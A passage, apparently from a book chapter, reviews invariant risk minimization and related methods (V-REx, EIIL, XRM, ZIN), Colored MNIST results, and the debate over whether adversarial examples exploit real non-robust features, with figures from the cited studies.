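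In this example, λ has to exceed about 41 before the X₁ rule scores better than the pooled rule, and for any finite λ the best rule still puts a little weight on X₂. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model, some invariance penalties remove a shortcut completely once they are strong enough, while others only shrink it. If the shortcut disappears at a lower penalty strength than the stable feature does, the strengths in between remove only the shortcut. The paper's experiments with small networks, including one on handwritten digits, supported these predictions.

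Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the example, with ten causes and ten effects. Some versions had a hidden variable that influenced the causes, the label and the effects. Others mixed the columns, so that no single column was a cause or an effect. With 1,000 samples from each of three environments, IRM recovered the true weights best in all eight set-ups. ICP tended to reject most of the true causes.

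### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a task with a misleading feature:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Flip the final label with probability p to get a colour code, and colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

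The probability p is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment, so the digit's colour predicts the final label correctly 80, 90 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. Its shape predicts the label correctly 75 percent of the time in all three. Shape corresponds to X₁ in the worked example, and colour to X₂. When shape and colour disagree in training, colour is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule in training ignores shape and is right 85 percent of the time on average.

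| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM did a little better on its training data than any general rule could, so it presumably memorized some of the labels. In the test environment it was wrong far more often than random guessing would be. IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test environment, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. It still did worse than the network trained on images without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM's predictions were not fully invariant, especially the most confident ones, and suspected that there were too few examples of those.

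The design favours IRM in two ways. Without the 25 percent label noise, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would gain little from using colour. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that ERM makes sense when some predictor has zero error in every environment. The test environment also reverses the relation between colour and label. If p were 0.15 there instead, a rule based on colour would be right 85 percent of the time and would do better than IRM.

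The experiment also assumes that colour never influences the label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) describes a variant of the task in which the label depends on colour even among digits of the same kind, so a method that discards colour loses information about the label. The paper proposes modelling how environments differ, which lets a predictor use colour when it matters and avoid relying on it too much when it doesn't.

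### Invariance as the main feature of causation

Arjovsky and colleagues make the broader claim that invariance is "the main feature of causation". Their examples are physical laws that don't fit into a causal graph, because it is hard to say which quantity causes which. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n of a gas, where R is a constant. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force between two masses a distance r apart, where G is a constant. Both laws hold across a wide range of experimental conditions. Newton's apple and the planets seem to have little in common, but they can be described with variables that obey the same equation. IRM searches for such variables in data from several environments.

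In *From Causal Graphs to Causal Invariance*, Bottou endorses a summary of IRM by Nisha Muktewar and Chris Wallace, who write that IRM makes invariance, rather than graphs, the defining feature of causality.

Arjovsky and colleagues consider every environment that an intervention could produce, as long as the average of Y given its causal parents stays the same, the noise in Y stays within a finite range and the causal graph has no loops. They state that a predictor is invariant across all these environments if and only if it uses only the causal parents of Y, and that this is also the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk.

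Real training data cover only a few of these environments, and a few may not be enough. Suppose we predict X₁ from Y in the worked example. The best coefficient is 1/2 whether σ² is 10 or 20, so the relation is invariant across both training environments even though Y is an effect of X₁. An environment that changed only the noise in Y would reveal this, but someone would have to think of including it.

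We can solve the gas law for pressure, volume or temperature, and all three versions are equally invariant. The equation therefore doesn't establish that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, rather than that the pressure raises the temperature. Woodward's account gives the relation a direction based on what would happen under an intervention. A statistical match between environments is weaker evidence of causation unless we know what changed between them.

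### Equal errors instead of equal classifiers

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler way to look for invariance. Their method, V-REx, requires the model to make about the same amount of error in every environment:

minimize β · Var(R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ)) + Σₑ Rₑ(θ) over θ

Here θ (theta) stands for all the model's parameters, m is the number of training environments, and Var is the variance of the risks across those environments. β (beta) sets the weight of the variance penalty, as λ does for the penalty in IRMv1. With β = 0 the method is ERM, and with a very large β it mainly equalizes the risks.

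V-REx is based on the idea that if a model's error rises from one training environment to another, it will probably rise further if the environment keeps changing in the same direction. On Colored MNIST, a rule based on colour is wrong 20 percent of the time in one training environment and 10 percent in the other, while a rule based on shape is wrong 25 percent of the time in both. V-REx therefore favours the shape rule if β is large enough, even though that rule has the higher error in both environments.

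V-REx scored 68.7 percent on the Colored MNIST test environment, only slightly better than IRM's 66.9 percent, which varied by 2.5 points between runs. According to a note to the results table, some of the table's results came from tuning on the test set. On a standard benchmark's version of the task, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52 percent when Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments.

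V-REx and IRM differ more when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the classes, the digits or the shades of colour were more common in one training environment than in the other. V-REx beat IRM in all three. With a large imbalance, they also tried 340 random settings on each version. IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx did so in only 4.4 percent of trials when the classes were unbalanced, 23.7 percent for digits and 2.0 percent for shades.

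V-REx has trouble when the label is noisier in some environments than in others. In the worked example, the X₁ rule has errors of 10 and 20, while the pooled rule has errors of about 0.92 and 0.96. The pooled rule has both the lower total error and the smaller variance, so V-REx selects it for every value of β. Krueger and colleagues likewise found that V-REx performed poorly on simulated tasks from the IRM paper in which the noise varied. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires some idea of how environments will differ, which neither method provides.

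### Recent variants

Several recent methods try to fix weaknesses in IRM or reduce the information it needs. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if a model's total training error is small, its gradient penalty must be small too, whatever features it uses. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly can therefore have a small penalty while relying on a spurious feature. This is most likely when the training environments are very similar, because the spurious feature then predicts well in all of them.

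Two methods, v-IRMv1 and mm-IRMv1, borrow from V-REx. Both compute a squared gradient for each example and average these within each environment. v-IRMv1 then penalizes the variance of the averages, while mm-IRMv1 penalizes an exaggerated version of the worst one. On simulated data with two fairly similar environments, mm-IRMv1 reduced the error in the weights of the true causes from 0.80 to 0.22. All the methods did worse as the environments became more alike.

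Average accuracy across four image collections was 48.4 percent for ERM, 68.2 percent for IRMv1 and 69.3 percent for v-IRMv1. The gap between ERM and the other methods comes almost entirely from Colored MNIST and a similar collection of coloured clothing images. On PACS, which mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches, ERM scored 76.7 percent and v-IRMv1 75.9 percent. v-IRMv1 improved on IRMv1 on Colored MNIST (68.1 percent against 64.7), but there is little sign that the new penalty helps on ordinary pictures.

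A drawback of the new penalty is that even a perfectly invariant rule incurs it when labels are noisy, because with squared error a single example's gradient is zero only if the prediction is exactly right or equal to zero. In the worked example, the X₁ rule's penalty would be 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other, compared with zero under IRMv1.

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, use unlabeled data to look for features whose own distribution is the same in every environment. One of their methods trains a network to split each image into an invariant part and a part specific to its environment. They tested it on MNIST digits with a white square in a corner that depended on the environment. A simple classifier identified the digit from the invariant part 84.5 percent of the time, and from the environmental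 part 36.2 percent of the time. Another classifier predicted the environment from the invariant part with 55.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The images in that test came from the training environments. In new environments, the network could often convert an image to a familiar setting when the square moved to a new corner, but it failed when the digits appeared in a new colour. A more basic difference from IRM is that a method that requires identical feature distributions can rule out causes, because a cause can become more common or more variable without changing how it affects the label. In the worked example, the variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 20, and no combination of X₁ and X₂ has the same variance in both environments, so such a method would have no features left to use.

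*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) requires labelled data in the order people collected them, but no division into environments. It trains a network to make good predictions from features in which a statistical detector finds no sign of change over time. The detector works like a series of bets that the data are changing, with winnings that grow if they are. In one simulation, a robot learned from demonstrations in which the colour of the table changed slightly after each third of the data. When the table later had a very different colour, ordinary training failed but Majumdar's method continued to work. The method suits data that change gradually, where any division into environments would be arbitrary. But it can only detect changes that happened during collection, and someone has to preserve the order of the data.

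Lopez-Paz, one of the four researchers who introduced IRM, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM over ERM has been limited, and gives two reasons. A label such as "cow" carries only a few bits of information, so many representations fit the same labels. The original objective is also so hard to optimize that researchers have had to rely on approximations such as IRMv1. Lopez-Paz still defends the principle and hopes to apply it to language models, because a written chain of reasoning can reveal which features led to an answer, provided that the model really used that reasoning.

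## The opposing case that prediction is enough, tested on features people cannot see

IRM gives up accuracy on its training data to drop features that might fail elsewhere. Someone who thinks prediction is enough would question whether anything is wrong with those features. If a pattern also improves predictions on *held-out data* (examples from the same source that were not used in training), it is very unlikely to be a coincidence of the training sample. It is a real regularity in whatever produced the data. On this view, people who call such a feature wrong are only saying that they would not have used it themselves.

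Non-robust features are a cleaner test of this view than backgrounds or hospital tokens, which people can see and already have opinions about. Because nobody can see non-robust features, the only reason to consider them good is that they predict the label.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. With photographs, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models make these mistakes because they respond to patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had seen the mistakes as a defect in the models, caused by statistical flukes or by the huge number of possible images.

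Their definitions apply to two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

- f is *useful* if it correlates with the label: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- f is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change δ to each input: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
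- f is *useful but non-robust* if it is useful and the second condition fails even for γ = 0.

Suppose f is always 1 or −1 on ordinary images and matches the label on 80 percent of them. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the allowed changes can lower y · f(x) by at most 0.2, the average stays at 0.4 or above and the feature is robust. If they can lower it by 1 on every image, the average can drop to −0.4, and the feature then points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training uses only the first definition, so it does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one.

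To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which they were the only helpful ones:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick a target class, say "cat". Alter the pixels slightly until the classifier's answer is "cat".
3. Label the altered picture "cat". To a person it looks like a mislabelled dog.
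4. Train a new classifier on nothing but such pictures, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version of the dataset, the target class was random, so what a person sees in a picture has almost no relation to its label. In the other, all pictures from the same original class got the same target, so the visible content consistently points to the wrong class. A classifier that learned from the visible content of this second set would label real dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong.

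| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers did far better, even though a person would consider every picture they were trained on mislabelled.

The same idea explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. If the pattern is in the data, networks trained separately will pick up similar versions of it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned more from these pictures were also more easily fooled by attacks made for the original network.

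Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon". A classifier treats a tail or a pair of ears like any other pattern that predicts equally well. People decide which changes to an image count as small, and a feature is non-robust only relative to that decision. They add that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

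This is the best evidence for the view that prediction is enough, but the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. The result therefore rules out flukes of the training sample, but not quirks of the collection itself. The rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would also do well on held-out images from those two hospitals.

### Bugs as well as features

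Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new classifier can learn from. An ordinary attack changes the picture in whatever way makes the target classifier favour the wrong class. Nakkiran's attack is also designed so that ten other classifiers, trained separately on the same data, still give the right answer. This removes any pattern that classifiers generally associate with the wrong class and keeps only what is peculiar to the target classifier. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of attack. The table gives the results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

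| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the target classifier | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained classifier | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered pictures: real photographs classified correctly | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered pictures: real photographs given the wrong class that their visible content had in training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

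With Nakkiran's attack, the new classifier learned to call dogs cats, as a person would have from those pictures. Even with the ordinary attack, it followed the visible content more often than the invisible pattern. But when Nakkiran limited the overall size of the change instead, it followed the visible content 27.3 percent of the time and the invisible pattern 33.2 percent.

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no fragile patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple rule solves it and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9 percent of 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training early gave a robust network, so the fragility came from memorizing the wrong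 labels.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed that some do, so fixing the bugs in models will not make the problem go away. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples do not fool other networks and that other networks learn nothing from them, as one would expect if attacks transfer because of shared features.

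Two other objections were about the experiment itself. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random-target version, a small alteration can add a faint trace of a visible feature, which a new classifier might learn from. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the fixed-target version rules this out, because relying on visible features there would lead the classifier to wrong answers. Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier merely copies what the old one learned, by training on its answers. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it copies features, but argued that these could help with real photographs only if they were already predictive.

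I think the claim that matters here still holds after this exchange. Nakkiran showed that adversarial vulnerability is not always a sign of useful features, but the useful features still exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) therefore separates adversarial examples that use these features from those that do not, and calls only the second kind "adversarial bugs".

### Real patterns, noise or artefacts

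Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a feature should not count as useful just because it helps a classifier. A meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of one class would also lead to correct classifications. They propose that a useful feature should help under several training methods. Besides ordinary training with labels, they used three methods that learn from images alone: matching differently altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise (diffusion). They trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original pictures.

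On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labels but 0.141 with diffusion and 0.074 with contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also transferred well between network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

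Ilyas and colleagues had also reported that ordinary training on pictures containing only robust features produces a robust classifier. Li and colleagues cast doubt on this when they repeated the experiment and found accuracy of only about 12 percent under a strong attack that limits the change to each pixel.

The low scores for non-robust features weaken the case for prediction less than they seem to. A network trained without labels is unlikely to keep a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them, so a real pattern could still score badly. Li and colleagues' standard is also partly a human one, since they justify it by supposing that the features people use would pass.

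Some non-robust features may be *artefacts*, a third possibility besides real patterns and noise. An artefact is a systematic pattern that comes from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. This Doppler effect can mislead a naive listener into thinking the horn has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. Non-robust features could similarly result from how a network processes images and still carry information about the label.

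Whether to use an artefact depends on the purpose. When engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot is useful for locating the jump in time but not for measuring the signal's height. In a recording of a heartbeat, it might help someone measure the rhythm but mislead someone setting a pacemaker's voltage. Held-out accuracy can't reveal this difference if the held-out data went through the same processing.

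A common way to detect artefacts is to study the same thing with very different methods and see which patterns recur. The evidence on non-robust features is mixed. They appear across network designs, so they are not artefacts of one design, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that many depend on training with labels. Even so, a feature that only some methods detect isn't necessarily an artefact, just as the colours that many birds see are real even though people can't see them.

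Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found behaviour on ordinary photographs that fits the artefact account. They compared a standard classifier with a robust one, which had undergone *adversarial training* on pictures altered to teach it to resist the alterations. On 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, the standard classifier alone was right about 10.0 percent of the time, and the robust one alone about 4.3 percent. They attribute the second group to non-robust patterns that mislead the standard classifier. Removing fine detail from the pictures in that group corrected 31.8 percent of the standard classifier's errors. But when they transplanted the fine detail into other photographs, the error carried over only 0.17 percent of the time, so the detail misleads only in combination with the rest of the picture.

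The 31.8 percent probably overstates the effect. The group was defined as pictures the standard classifier got wrong, so any change could only improve its score. Cropping 2 percent from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group, but others replaced them, so the group's size hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the problem lies in the relation between model and data rather than in particular images.

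Some non-robust features that look like noise may also be closely tied to things people can recognize. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that a classifier trained on data where only non-robust features were useful did much better than chance on test pictures where only robust features were useful. The two kinds of features must therefore overlap.

### Cameras, hospitals and attackers

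The invariance criterion depends only on how a feature relates to the label across environments, so none of this matters directly. The earlier feature matches the label on 80 percent of images, and we assume that both labels are equally common.

| Environment | Chance that y = 1 when f(x) = 1 |
|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80% |
| Hospital B | 80% |
| Someone reverses f on every image without knowing the labels | 20% |
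| An attacker who knows the labels sets f against them on every image | 0% |

The feature passes if the two hospitals are the only environments, but fails if either of the other rows is included. The verdict therefore depends only on whether deliberate pixel changes should count as environments.

Nakkiran objected to the definition of non-robust features because, for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same values on all the data and differs only on altered inputs. If the data include photographs from every camera, comparing cameras cannot distinguish the two features, so someone has to alter the images to tell them apart.

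The 80 percent in the second row is an assumption. The definition of a non-robust feature does not guarantee that it will still predict well at another hospital, and the closest experiment suggests that many would not. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features scored 59 percent on tissue slides (11 percent by guessing) and 82 percent on pneumonia X-rays (50 percent by guessing). Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described, since they did not use the fixed-target version of the experiment.

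They then tested the networks on images with added noise, blur, compression or changed contrast. The networks trained on non-robust features dropped to slightly above chance on four of the collections, but still did well on the pneumonia X-rays. Ordinary networks, which use all the features, also lost accuracy. On the tissue slides, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89 to 25 percent, and an adversarially trained network's fell from 76 to 46 percent.

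Real scanners differ in sharpness and contrast, so this is a reason to expect non-robust features to be unstable between hospitals. The evidence is indirect because the researchers made all the changes artificially, and they name independently collected images as a next step. A direct test would be to train a model on pictures whose only helpful features are non-robust, then measure how those features relate to the label at hospitals that contributed no training data.

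*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) offers some weak evidence on the other side. It reports that an attack learned on paintings, cartoons or medical images can fool ImageNet classifiers up to about 99 percent of the time. Networks are apparently sensitive to similar patterns whichever images the attack was learned on. But invariance requires a pattern to predict the same label in each collection of images, and a pattern can disturb a classifier without doing that.

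Mouton and colleagues recommend keeping non-robust features if the goal is accuracy on familiar images, and avoiding them if the images may change and safety matters most. A defender of pure prediction could accept this advice without deciding whether the features are good, but would still need to know what the new images will be like. A later chapter looks at whether using every feature helps prediction in new settings when the data are ordinary tables.

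### Does an attacker count as an environment?

IRM aims for the lowest worst-case error over the environments that interventions can produce. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) points out that this goal also describes adversarial training if the interventions are attacks rather than natural changes.

Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a more specific link to IRMv1. The IRMv1 penalty tests the effect of scaling a network's predictions. In the networks they studied, this has the same effect as scaling every pixel value, apart from some constant terms. If each environment consists of a single photograph, the penalty is therefore close to a penalty for sensitivity to slight brightening or darkening. The connection is weak because a real attacker looks for the most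 harmful change, not just a change in brightness.

An attack also differs from a hospital in an important way. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, write it as an equation in a structural equation model:

E ← M(X, Y, θ, U)

The alteration E depends on the image X, its label Y, the parameters θ of the model under attack, and chance U. Setting E to zero gives ordinary photographs, so an attack is formally an intervention. Features often depend on the label, as fever depends on flu, but dependence on θ is unusual. When someone retrains a pneumonia network, the attacker's best alteration changes, while the hospital's scanner stays the same. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats different attacks as environments and runs into this problem because the data shift throughout training, whereas methods for learning across environments usually assume that the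 environments are fixed.

*CausalAdv* also rejects the idea that adversarial examples are merely a human phenomenon. In its causal graph, a picture's content causes both the image and the label, while its style causes only the image. Networks are vulnerable because they learn correlations between style and label. But the researchers used human knowledge to draw this graph, and their reason for assuming that attacks exploit style is that the alterations don't change people's decisions. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) likewise proposes that non-robust features are non-causal correlations. It criticizes defining them as whatever attacks exploit, because that definition is circular. Both arguments rely on human vision at some point to identify the non-causal part of an image.

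A feature's stability under small pixel changes does not guarantee its stability under a change of setting. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did. Their analysis of a linear model explains why this can happen. If a model uses only the animal, an attacker who can make limited changes to an image can concentrate them all on the animal. If the model also uses the background, the attacker has to divide those changes between the two. Green pasture behind a cow thus helps a classifier withstand small pixel changes, but misleads it when the cow is on a beach. Some non-robust features may remain reliable when the setting changes, even though small pixel changes disrupt them.

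*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results from a larger comparison of 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Models that were robust to artificial changes, including attacks, often had little or no added robustness to differences between real collections of photographs.

Causal theory doesn't settle which changes to include. Arjovsky and colleagues include every intervention that leaves the average label given its causes unchanged. If the label is the animal that was in front of the camera, any change to the finished photograph qualifies, because it can't affect the animal. But that includes painting out the cow's ears or pasting in a camel's head, so every visible feature would fail along with the invisible ones. To keep the ears and reject the non-robust features, we have to allow only changes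 that look small to a person.

If the label is instead an annotator's answer, the picture causes the label. Changes that the annotator can't see don't affect the answer, so non-robust features are not causes and the criterion rejects them. Human perception is then part of the process that produces the label.

Researchers usually define "small" with a formula, such as a maximum change per pixel, but no simple formula matches what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to answer correctly on 87 percent of test images, however anyone changed the pixels within a set limit. The classifier was too stable, because it ignored changes within that limit that altered which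 digit people read. On images with such changes, it agreed with people on 60 percent of those made automatically and 12 percent of those made by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a better formula would be very hard to find. If we had a measure of distance that always put two pictures people label alike closer together than two they label differently, we could classify any new picture perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Defining which changes preserve a picture's label is therefore as hard as the original classification task. When Tramèr and colleagues changed pictures of digits themselves, they asked people whether the digit was still the same.

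## The case that human judgment remains: environments, labels and targets

Anyone who treats an attacker as an environment has to decide which changes to a picture to allow. Using hospitals or countries as environments also takes judgment. They exist whether or not anyone trains a classifier, but someone has to decide to sort the X-rays by hospital and not by year, ward or scanner, and what the label records. On the third view, whether a feature counts as invariant depends on these decisions, so a test of invariance relies on human judgment and can't replace it.

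### One set of pictures, two verdicts

A hypothetical dataset, similar to Colored MNIST, has 4,000 pictures of coloured digits with two equally common labels. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75 percent of the pictures, and its colour in 85 percent. Among pictures with the same label, shape and colour are independent, so both agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85, or 63.75 percent, of the pictures.

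Suppose that 2,000 pictures came from each of two sources, and that nobody recorded which came from where. Here are two histories that fit the same 4,000 pictures:

| What agrees with the label | All pictures | History A, source 1 | History A, source 2 | History B, source 1 | History B, source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 2,550 | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,105 | 1,445 |
| Shape only | 450 | 300 | 150 | 195 | 255 |
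| Colour only | 850 | 400 | 450 | 595 | 255 |
| Neither | 150 | 100 | 50 | 105 | 45 |
| Shape, in total | 75% | 75% | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| Colour, in total | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

In history A, shape is invariant and colour is spurious, while the reverse is true in history B. IRM would ideally keep shape in A and colour in B. ICP would return nothing in either case, because the labels are equally common in both sources and so the empty set passes. More pictures of the same kind would not help tell the histories apart, because both would produce the same totals.

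Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this problem is general. For any pooled data with invariant and spurious features, there is another process that produces exactly the same data but in which at least one of the spurious features is invariant. The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order. In history A, the shape comes first, then the label, then the colour. But we can also write

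P(colour, label, shape) = P(colour) · P(label | colour) · P(shape | label, colour)

and read the right-hand side as a recipe that draws a colour, then a label that depends on the colour, and then a shape. The recipe produces the same pictures, but now colour is the cause of the label.

The theorem implies that a method given only inputs and labels can't find the invariant features unless it assumes something about those features. There is still a fact about which history is true, and a record of each picture's source would establish it.

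### Letting the data choose the environments

Many datasets have no such record, so researchers have tried to work out the environments from the data. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed a method called EIIL:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the reference model.
2. Search for the division of the training data into two environments that makes the reference model look as unstable as possible, so that the same output goes with different labels in the two.
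3. Train a new model with IRM or a similar method, using these two environments.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model mostly learns colour. The ideal division puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first and always wrong in the second, while shape is right 75 percent of the time in both, so IRM drops colour. EIIL scored 68.4 percent on the test environment, and IRM with the original environments scored 65.5 percent. The difference is about the size of the variation between runs, but EIIL did at least as well without being given the environments.

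Lin and colleagues then tried EIIL on a second version of the task, in which colour is the invariant feature. The pooled training data have the same distribution in both versions. In the second version, shape agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one environment and 70 percent in the other, not 65 and 85 percent. In each test environment, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10 percent of the time.

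| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy, shape invariant (%) | Test accuracy, colour invariant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM given only the invariant feature | Not needed | 72.1 | 85.0 |

ERM relied on colour in both versions and EIIL removed it in both, so each failed on one. Only IRM, which was given the record of environments, did well on both.

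EIIL therefore assumes that the reference model has learned the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues found this weakness themselves. When they reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST from 25 percent to below 10 percent, shape became the better predictor, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed.

Without some such assumption, a search for environments could make any feature that isn't a perfect predictor look unstable. Shape, for example, would look unstable if the pictures whose shape agrees with the label were put in one environment and the rest in another. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that dividing data by arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance that IRM is supposed to find.

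*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) introduces a later method, XRM, which trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, XRM often changes the example's label to that network's wrong answer. This pushes both networks toward whatever is easiest to learn. Examples that either network gets wrong at the end of training form one environment, and the rest form the other.

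The researchers tested XRM on datasets in which some combinations of class and context are rare. Waterbirds, for example, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with few waterbirds on land. Each combination is a group, and the usual measure is accuracy on the worst group. The researchers combined each source of environments with GroupDRO, which trains a model to minimize error in the worst group. On six datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 70.3 percent with no environments, 80.1 percent with human-annotated environments, and 79.5 percent with XRM's. On a seventh dataset, made of coloured digits, it was 69.7 percent with XRM's environments and 10.1 percent with the human-annotated ones.

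The evaluation of XRM depends on human judgment, even though the method itself seems not to. Pezeshki and colleagues always measured accuracy on the worst group as human annotations define it. They showed that an algorithm can recover divisions that people already considered important, but not that these divisions are the right ones. Recovering them is still useful when annotation is expensive.

Pezeshki and colleagues also ran XRM on the two versions of the coloured-digit task. It scored 71 percent when shape was invariant and 57 percent when colour was, while ERM scored 37 and 85 percent. They conclude that nobody can tell from the pooled data which method to use, and they recommend XRM for problems in which we want a model to ignore the feature that is fastest to learn. Ignoring that feature is often reasonable for photographs, where a green background is easier to detect than a cow, but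 a person has to decide whether to do so.

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe the difficulty as circular: we need environments to find out which correlations are spurious, but we need to know which correlations are spurious to choose good environments. Their method learns which changes to the data, such as rotations, to use as environments. But the researchers choose the kinds of change it can pick from, and in doing so they already decide much of what should not matter. For example, a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, which is harmless in their task only because the label is whether a digit is below five, and neither digit is.

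### Using what people happened to record

Lin and colleagues' own solution is to infer environments from additional information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it. They prove that their method finds the invariant features if the additional information meets two conditions, and that it can fail if either is violated:

- Once we know the invariant features, the additional information tells us nothing more about the label.
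- For every spurious feature, some division based on the additional information reveals that its relation to the label changes.

The first condition rules out anything that directly causes the label or results from it. In one experiment, models learned to identify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on data from Africa. ERM scored 58.3 percent. The new method scored 66.1 percent when it inferred environments from latitude and longitude, but 62.5 percent when it used climate instead. Lin and colleagues explain that climate carries information about land cover, which violates the first condition. EIIL, which used neither, scored 64.8 percent.

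Someone therefore has to know enough about vegetation to prefer location to climate. The training data can't fully determine the choice, because checking the first condition requires knowing the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find.

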